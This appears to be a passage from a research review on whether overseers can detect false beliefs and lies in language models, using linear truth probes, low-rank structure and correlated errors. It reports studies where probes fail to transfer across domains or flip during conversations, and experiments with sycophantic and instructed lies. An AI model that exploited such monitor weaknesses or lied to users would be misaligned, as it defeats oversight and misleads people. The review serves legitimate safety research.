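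Vicidomini observed this kind of reversal in a direction that had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. A score that far below 0.5 means the direction still separates true sentences from false ones but ranks them in reverse, so flipping it would give 0.921. One extra label on a negated sentence would therefore correct most of the readings, provided we know which sentences count as negated.

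Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to build a lie detector that was 95 percent accurate on simple lies and 82 percent accurate on more complex ones. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepted that the direction might be a combination of other features rather than a basic feature of the model, since nobody can test it on every kind of text.

How well one direction works also depends on the material. On well-known facts, Vicidomini's single direction scored 0.938, close to a full probe trained on the whole hidden state. On obscurer facts it scored 0.792, against 0.854 for the full probe. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, completed only 32 percent of a sample of these facts correctly, so much of the shortfall is probably because the model lacks the facts, rather than because the probe misreads the hidden state. On a mixture of datasets, the single direction scored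 only 0.638, while the full probe reached about 0.84. Most of the missing information was therefore in the hidden state, but outside that one direction.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured the number of useful directions in the hidden states of 11 models. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They projected the hidden states onto the few directions that varied most closely with correctness and trained a probe on those directions alone. Every model scored highest with two to eight directions. GPT-2, for example, went from 0.72 with one direction to 0.76 with three, then fell to 0.62 with 32. The extra directions may still carry information about truth, because the fall could also come from the probe fitting noise, which a probe with a limited number of labels tends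 to do when it has more inputs. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, one direction gave 0.927 and two gave 0.951, so the second direction added little.

Within this small space, Cho and colleagues needed only two averages, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, and they classified a new answer by whichever was closer. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, which they describe as 90 percent of the value with all the data. (An earlier version of *The Confidence Manifold*, which covered nine models, gave 89 percent and a range of three to eight dimensions.) The 90 percent figure overstates the method's performance, because guessing already scores 0.5. With 25 labels, the improvement over guessing was a little under three quarters of the improvement with all the data. With 100 labels, the score was 0.76, almost the full value.

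*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fits separate directions for "is true" and "is false" and finds that they are not exact opposites. The matrix containing both directions had an effective rank between 1.73 and 1.93. This number would be close to one if the directions nearly shared a line, and two if they were at right angles and equally strong. A statement can therefore move away from "true" without moving equally far towards "false".

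The counts of one, two and eight don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different sentences and different ways of counting. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions also depend heavily on the layer and the type of task, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a range from general directions to domain-specific ones. Most of the models in these experiments are small by current standards. Cho and colleagues' models have between 124 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Vicidomini's have about 3 billion or fewer. Larger models might use a simpler or more complicated format.

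### Why a model might learn such a direction

A model trained only to predict text gets no labels marking statements as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it might learn to tell them apart because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can predict the second better.

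As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. The annotators marked about 2.1 percent of the events as not having happened, so by chance two events would both be marked that way about 0.044 percent of the time. For two events from the same article, the figure was 0.09 percent. This support is only indirect, because an article that correctly reports that a merger did not happen is making a true statement.

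They then built an artificial language in which each text names a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A network that detects whether the first attribute is correct can use that to predict whether the second will be. If there are many possible attributes, this saves −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits for each prediction of the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

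Even the smaller benefit, with ρ at 99 percent, was enough for a one-layer network to learn to represent truth linearly. The network memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training examples, but a linear probe began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident of a correct second attribute when the first had been wrong.

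A mathematical analysis of a simplified version shows how this can work. The network adds a signal from the subject to a signal from the attribute. If the attribute matches the one in memory, parts of the two signals cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalization step, of a kind common in language models, then rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies what remains of the shorter ones. This makes the network more confident after a true statement than after a false one. It also allows a linear probe to separate the two cases, which would be impossible without the normalization step.

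Real language models are far more complicated, and Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism. One prediction held in Llama-3-8B. The probability of the correct completion fell by a factor of about 4.5 when a factual statement followed two false sentences instead of two true ones. Adding the difference between the true and false averages to the hidden states tended to raise that probability again.

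### What the direction reads

In the artificial language, "true" means the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training data. If most of the texts gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would learn to treat Canberra as the error. Labels for statements about Paris or Zagreb would not reveal the mistake, because the direction would correctly match what the network believes.

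Something similar happens in real models. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual questions and sorted the wrong answers by their origin. They blocked information from passing from the subject of the question to the point where the model answers. If blocking it changed the model's predictions more for a wrong answer than it did on average for correct ones, they inferred that the error came from a learned association with the subject. For example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may correctly answer that he studied there and wrongly answer that he was born there.

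For LLaMA, detection methods separated correct answers quite well from errors that did not rest on a learned association, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors that did, the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69, because the hidden states largely overlapped with those of correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether what it recalls is true. About 16 percent of LLaMA's errors rested on a learned association. The share was nearly 30 percent among the best-known subjects, so these errors may be more common in everyday use than in the sample as a whole.

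The results of Cho and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. On TruthfulQA's misconceptions, Qwen2-7B's own estimates of whether an answer was true had an AUROC of only 0.64, but a labelled probe reached 0.94. Part of the gap may come from what the probe learned from the labels, since probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored close to chance on other datasets. But contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, still scored 0.80. A likely explanation is that the training text also contains well-known corrections of these famous misconceptions, so the model can repeat a misconception while its hidden state also reflects the correction. When the training text contains an error but no correction, the model has no way to learn that the statement is false, and the error will probably fall on the "true" side with the facts.

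## Where a truth direction stops working

A truth direction would be most valuable on subjects where nobody can check the answers. To use it there, an overseer has to find and orient the direction on one subject and then trust it on another. That trust would be justified if the model had what Herrmann and Levinstein call *uniformity*, which means it represents truth the same way in every domain, so one decoding scheme works for all of them. Suppose a model used the same line in hidden-state space for geography and chemistry, but put "true" at opposite ends. Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two schemes, and an overseer would need an anchor for each subject.

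Uniformity comes in degrees. At one extreme, a single truth direction works for every sentence, and at the other, no direction works consistently even within a narrow topic. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in between. They also treat uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on what we know. For example, probes tend to work better at later layers when sentences are more logically complex. If we had a rule that told us which layer to read for each sentence, we could decode all of them with one method, even though the information is in different layers.

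### Probes that disagree about the direction

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues make the most direct case against a shared direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They asked three models, with up to 8 billion parameters, questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic word problems. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict these marks from the answering model's hidden state at the end of the answer.

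A probe trained on one dataset usually did much worse on another. The exceptions were datasets of similar questions, such as TriviaQA and NQ, which both ask for general knowledge. The directions themselves also differed. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For most pairs of probes it was below 0.5, while for TriviaQA and NQ it was above 0.7. (The word "orthogonal" in the title is a little strong, since a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees.)

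Probes trained on six datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. Replacing the single probe with 16 small neural networks and a component that chose among them did not help. When trained on all seven datasets, though, one linear probe did only slightly worse than the seven specialized probes. So there is a direction that works, or nearly works, on all seven tasks, but labels from six of them were not enough to find it.

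An overseer could try to compensate by accepting an answer only when the probe gives it a very high score. Azizian and colleagues tested this, aiming to accept at most 30 percent of the wrong answers on a new task. Ordinary probes accepted 34 percent on average, and about 69 percent or more on the worst fifth of the tests. The most cautious method lowered the average to 9 percent but accepted only 24 percent of the right answers.

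Armstrong and colleagues compared directions for three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), a high-school biology test from the MMLU collection, and TruthfulQA. In five models, most of the cosines between directions were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. They also used the ARC-Challenge direction to choose answers on other tests. The table below shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

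| Direction and test | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science direction on science | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Science direction on biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Science direction on world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Science direction on TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA direction on TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| Science direction on HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

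The science direction worked about as well on biology as on science, although in Qwen the two subjects' directions were almost at right angles. The biology direction did not improve Qwen's accuracy on biology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it was poorly estimated, because the biology test provided only 10 to 30 examples to work from.

Such noise can make two estimates of the same direction look unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, errors are nearly always at right angles to each other and to the true direction. If each estimate is the true direction plus an error three times as long, the cosine between them is about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model has two notions of truth. The accuracy figures are better evidence, and they indicate that TruthfulQA needs its own labels, while biology and history can use labels from science. The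 losses on HellaSwag matter less here because that test involves choosing the most natural continuation of a passage, which need not depend on truth.

### Facts the model recalls and answers it must compute

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder. Their simplest statements place one city in a country. Others join two such statements with "and", or give the number of listed cities in a country, for example that exactly two cities out of Munich, Athens, Dortmund, Paris and Beijing are German. The only facts needed to judge any of these statements are which countries the cities are in.

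In Llama-3.1-8B, a truth direction found on single facts carried over well to negated facts and to pairs of facts, at least in the later layers. It also worked for counts over two cities, which a model can verify by checking each city without keeping a tally. It largely failed on counts over five cities. Training a probe on the two-city counts helped little, giving an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city counts. A probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain a good deal of information about which counts were right.

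Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, scored 0.96 on facts about cities, but probes trained on statements with two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three. The problem may lie in the model as well as the probe. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation statements scored only 0.59 on statements of the same kind. A small model that reads such a statement without writing out any steps may not have worked out whether it is true, in which case it has no belief for a probe to detect.

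A truth direction can also change with the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for recalled facts were nearly at right angles to those for the bare statements. But different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions, and asking the question improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. An overseer can avoid much of this problem by always using the same question. Unfamiliar wording in the statement itself is harder to avoid. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that, in all four model families it covers, true and false statements became harder to separate as they became less like the text the models had probably been trained on.

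### General and specific directions in one model

Other experiments found far more transfer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple factual statements and found that they also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or", and on answers to questions. They also found that more capable models were more uniform. In Llama-2-7B, probes trained on plain sentences failed on negated ones for all six topics, whereas in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct they succeeded on all six. (Success here means only an AUROC above 0.5.)

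*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, tries to reconcile the two sets of results. Its main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, meaning judgments of whether an action is wrong

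Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and they transferred well to the other four kinds. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, so model size cannot fully explain the difference from Azizian and colleagues' results. The task probably matters too. The statements here are short, mostly well known, and not written by the model, whereas Azizian and colleagues' probes had to detect mistakes in the model's own answers.

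Ying and colleagues then tested two kinds of lying. To produce sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who had expert credentials and favored a different answer from the model's first one. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a lie. For the second kind, they told the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Here they counted a true statement as the lie, because it departs from what the user asked for.

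Probes trained on the five kinds of statement did little better than guessing on either kind of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, worse than guessing, partly because true statements counted as dishonest in its training data. But a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every domain, about as well as the best specialized probes. As with Azizian and colleagues' seven tasks, there was a direction that worked across all the domains, but training on single domains did not find it.

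Further training can also move these directions. Probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, before the developers trained them to act as assistants. In the assistant versions, they scored 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. An overseer who has labelled one version of a model should therefore retest the direction on the next version.

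### A better measure of whether two probes agree

Ying and colleagues also explain why plain cosines can be so misleading. Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states contain 8,192 numbers, but in these data almost all of the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along the other directions without it affecting any classification. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it. If a and b are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, the weighted cosine is

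aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The weighted cosine of two probes is the correlation between the scores they give to the test statements. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a plain cosine of (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, so they seem nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25), or 0.995, because both scores depend almost entirely on the first number.

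The weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the plain cosine. For instance, the plain cosine between the probes for definitional and empirical statements was near zero, yet the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. The near-right angles that Azizian and Armstrong and their colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence by themselves that probes fail to transfer. This criticism does not affect the drops in accuracy that they measured.

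An overseer can't use the weighted cosine to predict whether a direction will work on a new subject, because one of the two probes it compares has to be trained on labels from that subject. For a weaker test that needs no such labels, the overseer could take probes from two familiar subjects and compare their scores on the new one. If the scores disagree, at least one probe has stopped working, but the test would miss cases where both fail in the same way.

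### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

A probe trained on one subject can fail on another even if the model represents truth the same way for both. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the first is always 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. For statements about cities, the second number also correlates with truth, so a probe trained on them may rely on it. That probe can then fail on sums, where the second number depends on whether the stated total is even or odd.

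| Statement | First number | Second number | Score from city probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| False, about a city | −1 | −3 | −20 |
| True sum, even total | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| True sum, odd total | 1 | −3 | −16 |
| False sum, even total | −1 | 3 | 16 |
| False sum, odd total | −1 | −3 | −20 |

Subtracting the false city statement from the true one gives the direction (2, 6), which produces the scores in the last column. If a positive score means "true", this probe is right about every city but only half of the sums. The first number alone separates true from false in all six rows, so the probe's errors don't show that the model lacks a general truth direction. A few labelled sums would reveal this, but more labelled cities would not, because the two numbers always rise and fall together for cities.

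Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced an extreme case with a model that had learned to tell allies a secret truthfully and to lie to rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, and one trained on both scored 1.000. (The prompt stated the secret, so the probe may have read a copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.)

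The same example shows why a general direction may not help an overseer much, even if it exists. An overseer with labels for cities and sums can discard the second number. But a real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and many different directions will fit the labels from both subjects. Those directions may classify medical claims differently, and without medical labels the overseer can't tell which to use. Showing that one direction works for every subject requires labels from every subject, and an overseer who had those could train a separate probe for each one instead.

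A general direction could still be useful if labelling a wide enough variety of subjects made it likely to work on a new one. The evidence is mixed. Azizian and colleagues found that six tasks were not enough. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), cited by Ying and colleagues, trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that they transferred robustly to new tasks. But Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained probes.

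Successful transfer can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie detector for a small Qwen model that transferred perfectly between subjects such as geography and science, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But the lies in every subject followed the same template, which the detector may have learned to recognize. Changing the subject is a weak test if the format stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues changed the format by using the direction from their multiple-choice science test to choose among answers a model had written freely. Accuracy fell from 36.0 to 35.3 percent, while perfect choices would have given 46.7 percent.

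It is also unclear whether models use the general direction at all. Ying and colleagues added various truth directions to the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one domain raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio about 5 percent larger. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction may have done badly because it mixes factual knowledge with sycophancy. Ying and colleagues also raise the possibility that the general direction is only a combination of specific ones, which a probe can read but which has no separate effect on the model's answers. Such a combination could work well on the domains that went into it, but there would be no particular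 reason to expect it to work on others.

### Statements that change sides during a conversation

Even on a single subject, a direction may soon stop tracking truth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the incorrect answers fell on the "factual" side.

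The direction may have represented only the answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a new direction that stayed correct in both settings. They tested the new direction by replaying two conversations as though the model had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god.

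Correct answers to general questions mostly stayed on the "factual" side throughout, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, the correct and incorrect answers switched sides. The model's own answers also changed. Its accuracy on questions related to the chakra conversation fell from 77.8 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent. The chakra case is stronger evidence than the case about the model's consciousness, because it is debatable which answers about a model's consciousness are correct.

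When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the direction flipped back and forth with the role. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. That distinction is less clear if a belief is whatever best predicts how the model answers and acts, because the flipped values predicted its answers during the conversation better than the original ones did. The flipping was somewhat weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and nearly absent in one with 4 billion, so it may be more of a problem in larger models.

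This makes it risky to rely on a general anchor. If an overseer checked the direction in the middle of the chakra conversation by asking about sound in a vacuum, the check would probably succeed, and the overseer would then misread the model's answers about chakras. To detect the flip, the overseer has to use an anchor about the conversation's topic after the conversation has begun.

### How many sets of labels

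We can roughly estimate from these experiments how many sets of labels an overseer needs. Azizian and colleagues' seven datasets seem to fall into three to five groups that could each share a direction. Ying and colleagues' five kinds of statement could share one set, but the two kinds of lying each needed their own, making three sets for seven domains. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, school science, biology and history could share a set, but TruthfulQA needed another. So an overseer might need about half as many sets as there are datasets, and sometimes more than half. Each experiment covered only a few kinds of material, so nobody knows how many groups there would be across everything people ask a model.

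Suppose each set takes 50 labelled questions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, and a model's work covers 20 groups of subjects and five kinds of context, such as neutral questions, pressure from a user and long role-plays. If every combination needs its own labels, the overseer needs 100 sets, or 5,000 labels. If the overseer can collect labels for subjects and contexts separately and then combine them in one probe, 25 sets would be enough, or 1,250 labels. The success of Ying and colleagues' joint probe gives some hope that combining labels this way would work, but the sycophantic lies in their data all concerned science and related subjects, so they did not test whether it does.

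Either number would be small for a model with millions of beliefs, but some of the sets may be impossible to collect. If experts can't verify any answers to the hardest questions in a field, they would have to use labels from easier ones. In Poulis and colleagues' experiment, even going from two cities to five was too large a step.

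## Correlations between answers, within one model and across many

Even a perfect probe would only show what a model believes. To learn from a few anchors which beliefs are false, an overseer needs links between the errors, and correlations between answers are a natural place to look for them. Several studies have found a surprisingly low rank in large tables of answers, either from one model responding to many texts or from many models responding to the same questions. The rank of the second kind of table is the survey rank defined earlier. A low rank in either kind does not by itself mean that there are few free choices, but the correlations behind it might still help an overseer find errors.

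### One model's scores for many continuations

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied a table called the logit matrix. Each row is a text the model might have read, such as "Marie Curie was a physicist." Each column combines a continuation, such as "She was born in", with a candidate for the next word, such as "Warsaw". Each entry is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the candidate after reading the row's text and the continuation, minus the average of this logarithm over the model's vocabulary. With enough columns, a row contains enough information to predict how the model would continue that row's text, including any factual claims it would make.

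If every continuation is empty, the table has a fairly low rank because a model computes its scores for the next word from a single hidden state, and the rank can't exceed the number of entries in that state. Golowich and colleagues point out that this argument fails for longer continuations, where the rank could in principle grow exponentially with the length of the text.

They collected about 10,000 texts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia and used the 50 likeliest next words for each continuation, for a table of about five billion entries. They then ranked the table's singular values, or factor strengths, from largest to smallest. In OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the strength of the i-th factor was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536, so the 100th factor was about 8 percent as strong as the first. The other trained models, all with fewer than 2 billion parameters,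 also mostly had exponents slightly above one half.

If we keep the r strongest factors and discard the rest, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded strengths. With an exponent above one half, the squares shrink fast enough that their sum stays bounded however large the table grows, so for any accuracy we choose, some fixed rank achieves it at every table size. With an exponent below one half, the sum grows without limit, and the rank we need for a close fit grows in proportion to the table. Before training, OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, below one half, so the structure comes from what a model learns and not from its design.

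In a table of low rank, many rows are close to weighted sums of other rows. These relations between texts might have held only for the sampled continuations, so Golowich and colleagues shuffled the words of all the continuations into nonsense and computed a new table for the same texts. Many of the relations persisted. They also largely carried over from one model to another, except when one of the two was untrained.

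### How low the rank is

We can use the fitted power law to estimate how much of the table a given rank captures. These estimates are our calculations, not measurements by Golowich and colleagues. The squared strengths are proportional to 1/i^1.072, so the first 100 add up to 4.51 and the first 10,000 to 7.32. The first 100 therefore account for 62 percent of the total for the first 10,000. In an unlimited table, the squares would add up to 14.47.

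| | Table of size 10,000 | Unlimited table |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the squared total at rank 100 | 62 percent | 31 percent |
| Rank needed for 90 percent | about 2,600 | about 4 × 10¹³ |

As the theorem implies, a fixed rank captures 90 percent of a table of any size, but that rank is about 6,000 times the number of parameters in the model. It is this large because doubling the rank removes only about 5 percent of the remaining squared error in a table of unlimited size.

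The extrapolation is very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.536, a rank of about 57,000 would be enough for 90 percent. But Golowich and colleagues found that the exponent tended to fall slightly as their tables grew, and if it eventually fell below one half, no fixed rank would be enough. Their fit also leaves out the strongest factor, so the shares in the table describe only what remains. The same calculation with the untrained model's exponent gives 25 percent for rank 100 at size 10,000, so training makes the table much easier to compress, but the rank needed is still far larger than the number of facts a person could check.

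### What a good fit can miss

A low-rank table can be close to the real one on average and still be badly wrong about particular facts. Suppose the two agree on 999 entries out of every 1,000 and differ by 7 on the other one. The average error is 0.007. But the entries are logarithms, so a difference of 7 makes a word about 1,100 times too likely or too unlikely, which is enough to change the answer from "Warsaw" to "Vienna".

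*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses an average of this kind because it fits real models better than a requirement that every entry be close. In a test on another version of OLMo, the average error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times as large. The average also gives more weight to texts the model is likely to produce, so rare subjects count for little.

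The entries depend on much more than facts. The scores for thousands of words shift at once depending on whether the next word should be a noun, whether the text is an encyclopedia entry or a novel, and whether it is in English. For each of ten texts, Golowich and colleagues listed the text with the most similar row. A passage about an airstrip in Nigeria was closest to one about a military base in Canada that had become a municipal airport. A sentence about a German submarine of the Second World War was closest to one about a German floatplane of the 1910s. The texts in each pair share a topic and a style, which help to predict the next word, but knowing where the Nigerian airstrip is doesn't help to locate the Canadian base.

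Even a model whose logit matrix has exactly low rank can depend on many free choices. Suppose a model reads 100 digits, each 0 or 1, and then predicts whether a secret selection of them contains an odd number of 1s, with occasional random errors. It only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, and its logit matrix can have a rank of just two. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, so the model's behavior depends on 100 free choices, one for each digit. Golowich and colleagues note that researchers widely believe no efficient method can recover the selection from random examples of this kind.

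The follow-up paper proves that someone who can choose the texts and see the model's scores can efficiently build a close copy of any model whose logit matrix is close enough to low rank. Real models don't yet meet the proof's conditions, because their error falls only as the rank to the power −0.1 and the proof needs it to fall much faster. If they did, the result would help an overseer read a model's beliefs efficiently. It wouldn't help the overseer judge whether those beliefs are true, because an accurate copy would reproduce the model's errors along with its knowledge.

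### Ability minus difficulty

Tables that compare many models have a closer connection to errors, because their entries usually show whether an answer was right. Each row is a question, each column is a model, and each entry is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Psychologists developed a method called item response theory to analyze such tables for people taking tests. In its simplest form, it gives each model m an ability θₘ and each question i a difficulty bᵢ:

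log-odds that model m answers question i correctly = θₘ − bᵢ

A model with an ability of 2 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1, and a 12 percent chance if the difficulty is 4. A common extension multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a third number, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In both versions, a model with a higher ability has a better chance on every question.

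For 50 models and 1,000 questions, the formula describes 50,000 log-odds with 1,050 numbers, and the table of log-odds has a rank of at most two. But the formula gives only probabilities. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, we can predict about 100 errors but, as with the 1,000 unrelated facts, not which answers will be wrong. If the outcomes are independent, the remaining uncertainty is equivalent to about 469 fair coin flips, compared with 1,000 if we knew nothing.

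A more basic problem is that an overseer needs an answer key to fill in such a table. If nobody can answer a question, the overseer can't mark responses to it as 1 or 0, and so can't estimate its difficulty. When the difficulty is known, the overseer normally has the answer already and doesn't need to infer it.

### Whether one factor is enough

Very few factors are needed to explain models' total scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiled a table of public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Only 23 percent of the table was filled, but two factors explained over 90 percent of the variation in its complete parts. Scores on five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of about 4 points out of 100. Matrix completion worked here much as Candès and Recht described, even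 though the available entries were far from a random sample.

But each entry in that table is an average over many questions, so even a perfectly predicted score doesn't show which questions the model gets wrong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves recommend running a benchmark to find out where a model fails.

The main factor may also have little to do with what models know about particular subjects. In an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), the dominant factor behind a large collection of scores appeared to be mostly a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, and this alone produces strong correlations between benchmarks that share no content.

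Studies of individual questions give more complicated results. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analyzed the answers of 29 models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. If models had separate abilities in chemistry, history and so on, their patterns of right and wrong answers should be more alike for questions from the same field. Subject labels explained 3.5 percent of the variance in the main patterns, little more than the average of 3.1 percent for simulated models with a single ability.

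After subtracting the effect of general ability, Sharma and colleagues also found that pairs of questions from the same subject were hardly more correlated than pairs from different subjects. This is discouraging for sparse anchoring, because it suggests that if a model unexpectedly gets one chemistry question wrong, we learn almost nothing extra about its other chemistry answers. With only 29 models, the test could have missed weak correlations. The questions are also deliberately varied, so questions about closely related facts might be more strongly correlated.

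One of their measures did point to more than one factor. When they ranked the models separately in each subject, the median correlation between rankings was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in simulations with a single ability. So models have relative strengths in some subjects, even though the questions don't fall into groups by subject. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also rejected a single factor but found no stable number of factors to replace it.

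*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of models with similar total scores being right on different questions. It covers 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two of the models gave 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, yet on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect about 2,830 such questions. So knowing which questions one model got wrong helps somewhat in predicting the other's errors, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

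Luo and colleagues extended the formula by placing each model and each question on a map and subtracting the distance between them from the log-odds. This lets a model do better on some kinds of question than its overall ability would suggest. In a test on 100 of the models, the map improved predictions of held-out answers, even after the researchers had accounted for the task and for which option was correct. The average log loss fell from 0.354 to 0.332, which is about 0.48 bits per answer, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. At that rate, predictions of which of a model's 5,761 answers are right would still leave roughly 2,800 bits of uncertainty. A better method could reduce this number, but these correlations are far from settling individual answers.

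Some of the patterns on the map came from models' answering habits. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 questions with the answer "Yes" and 128 with the answer "No". One model, BgGPT, got all of the first group right and all of the second group wrong, while another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the opposite. BgGPT apparently said "Yes" to everything. A handful of anchors would reveal this habit, so its 250 answers involve very few free choices. But knowing the habit would not settle any other question, because a model that always says "Yes" gives no information about which answers really are "Yes". The model that never carries, described earlier, is different because we can work out the right sum once we know what went wrong.

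### The same wrong answers

An overseer without an answer key might compare several models and treat disagreement as a sign of error. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. They found that two models often chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

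| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60 percent | 33 percent |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, design and size. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and if the trend has continued, the best current models share even more of their errors.

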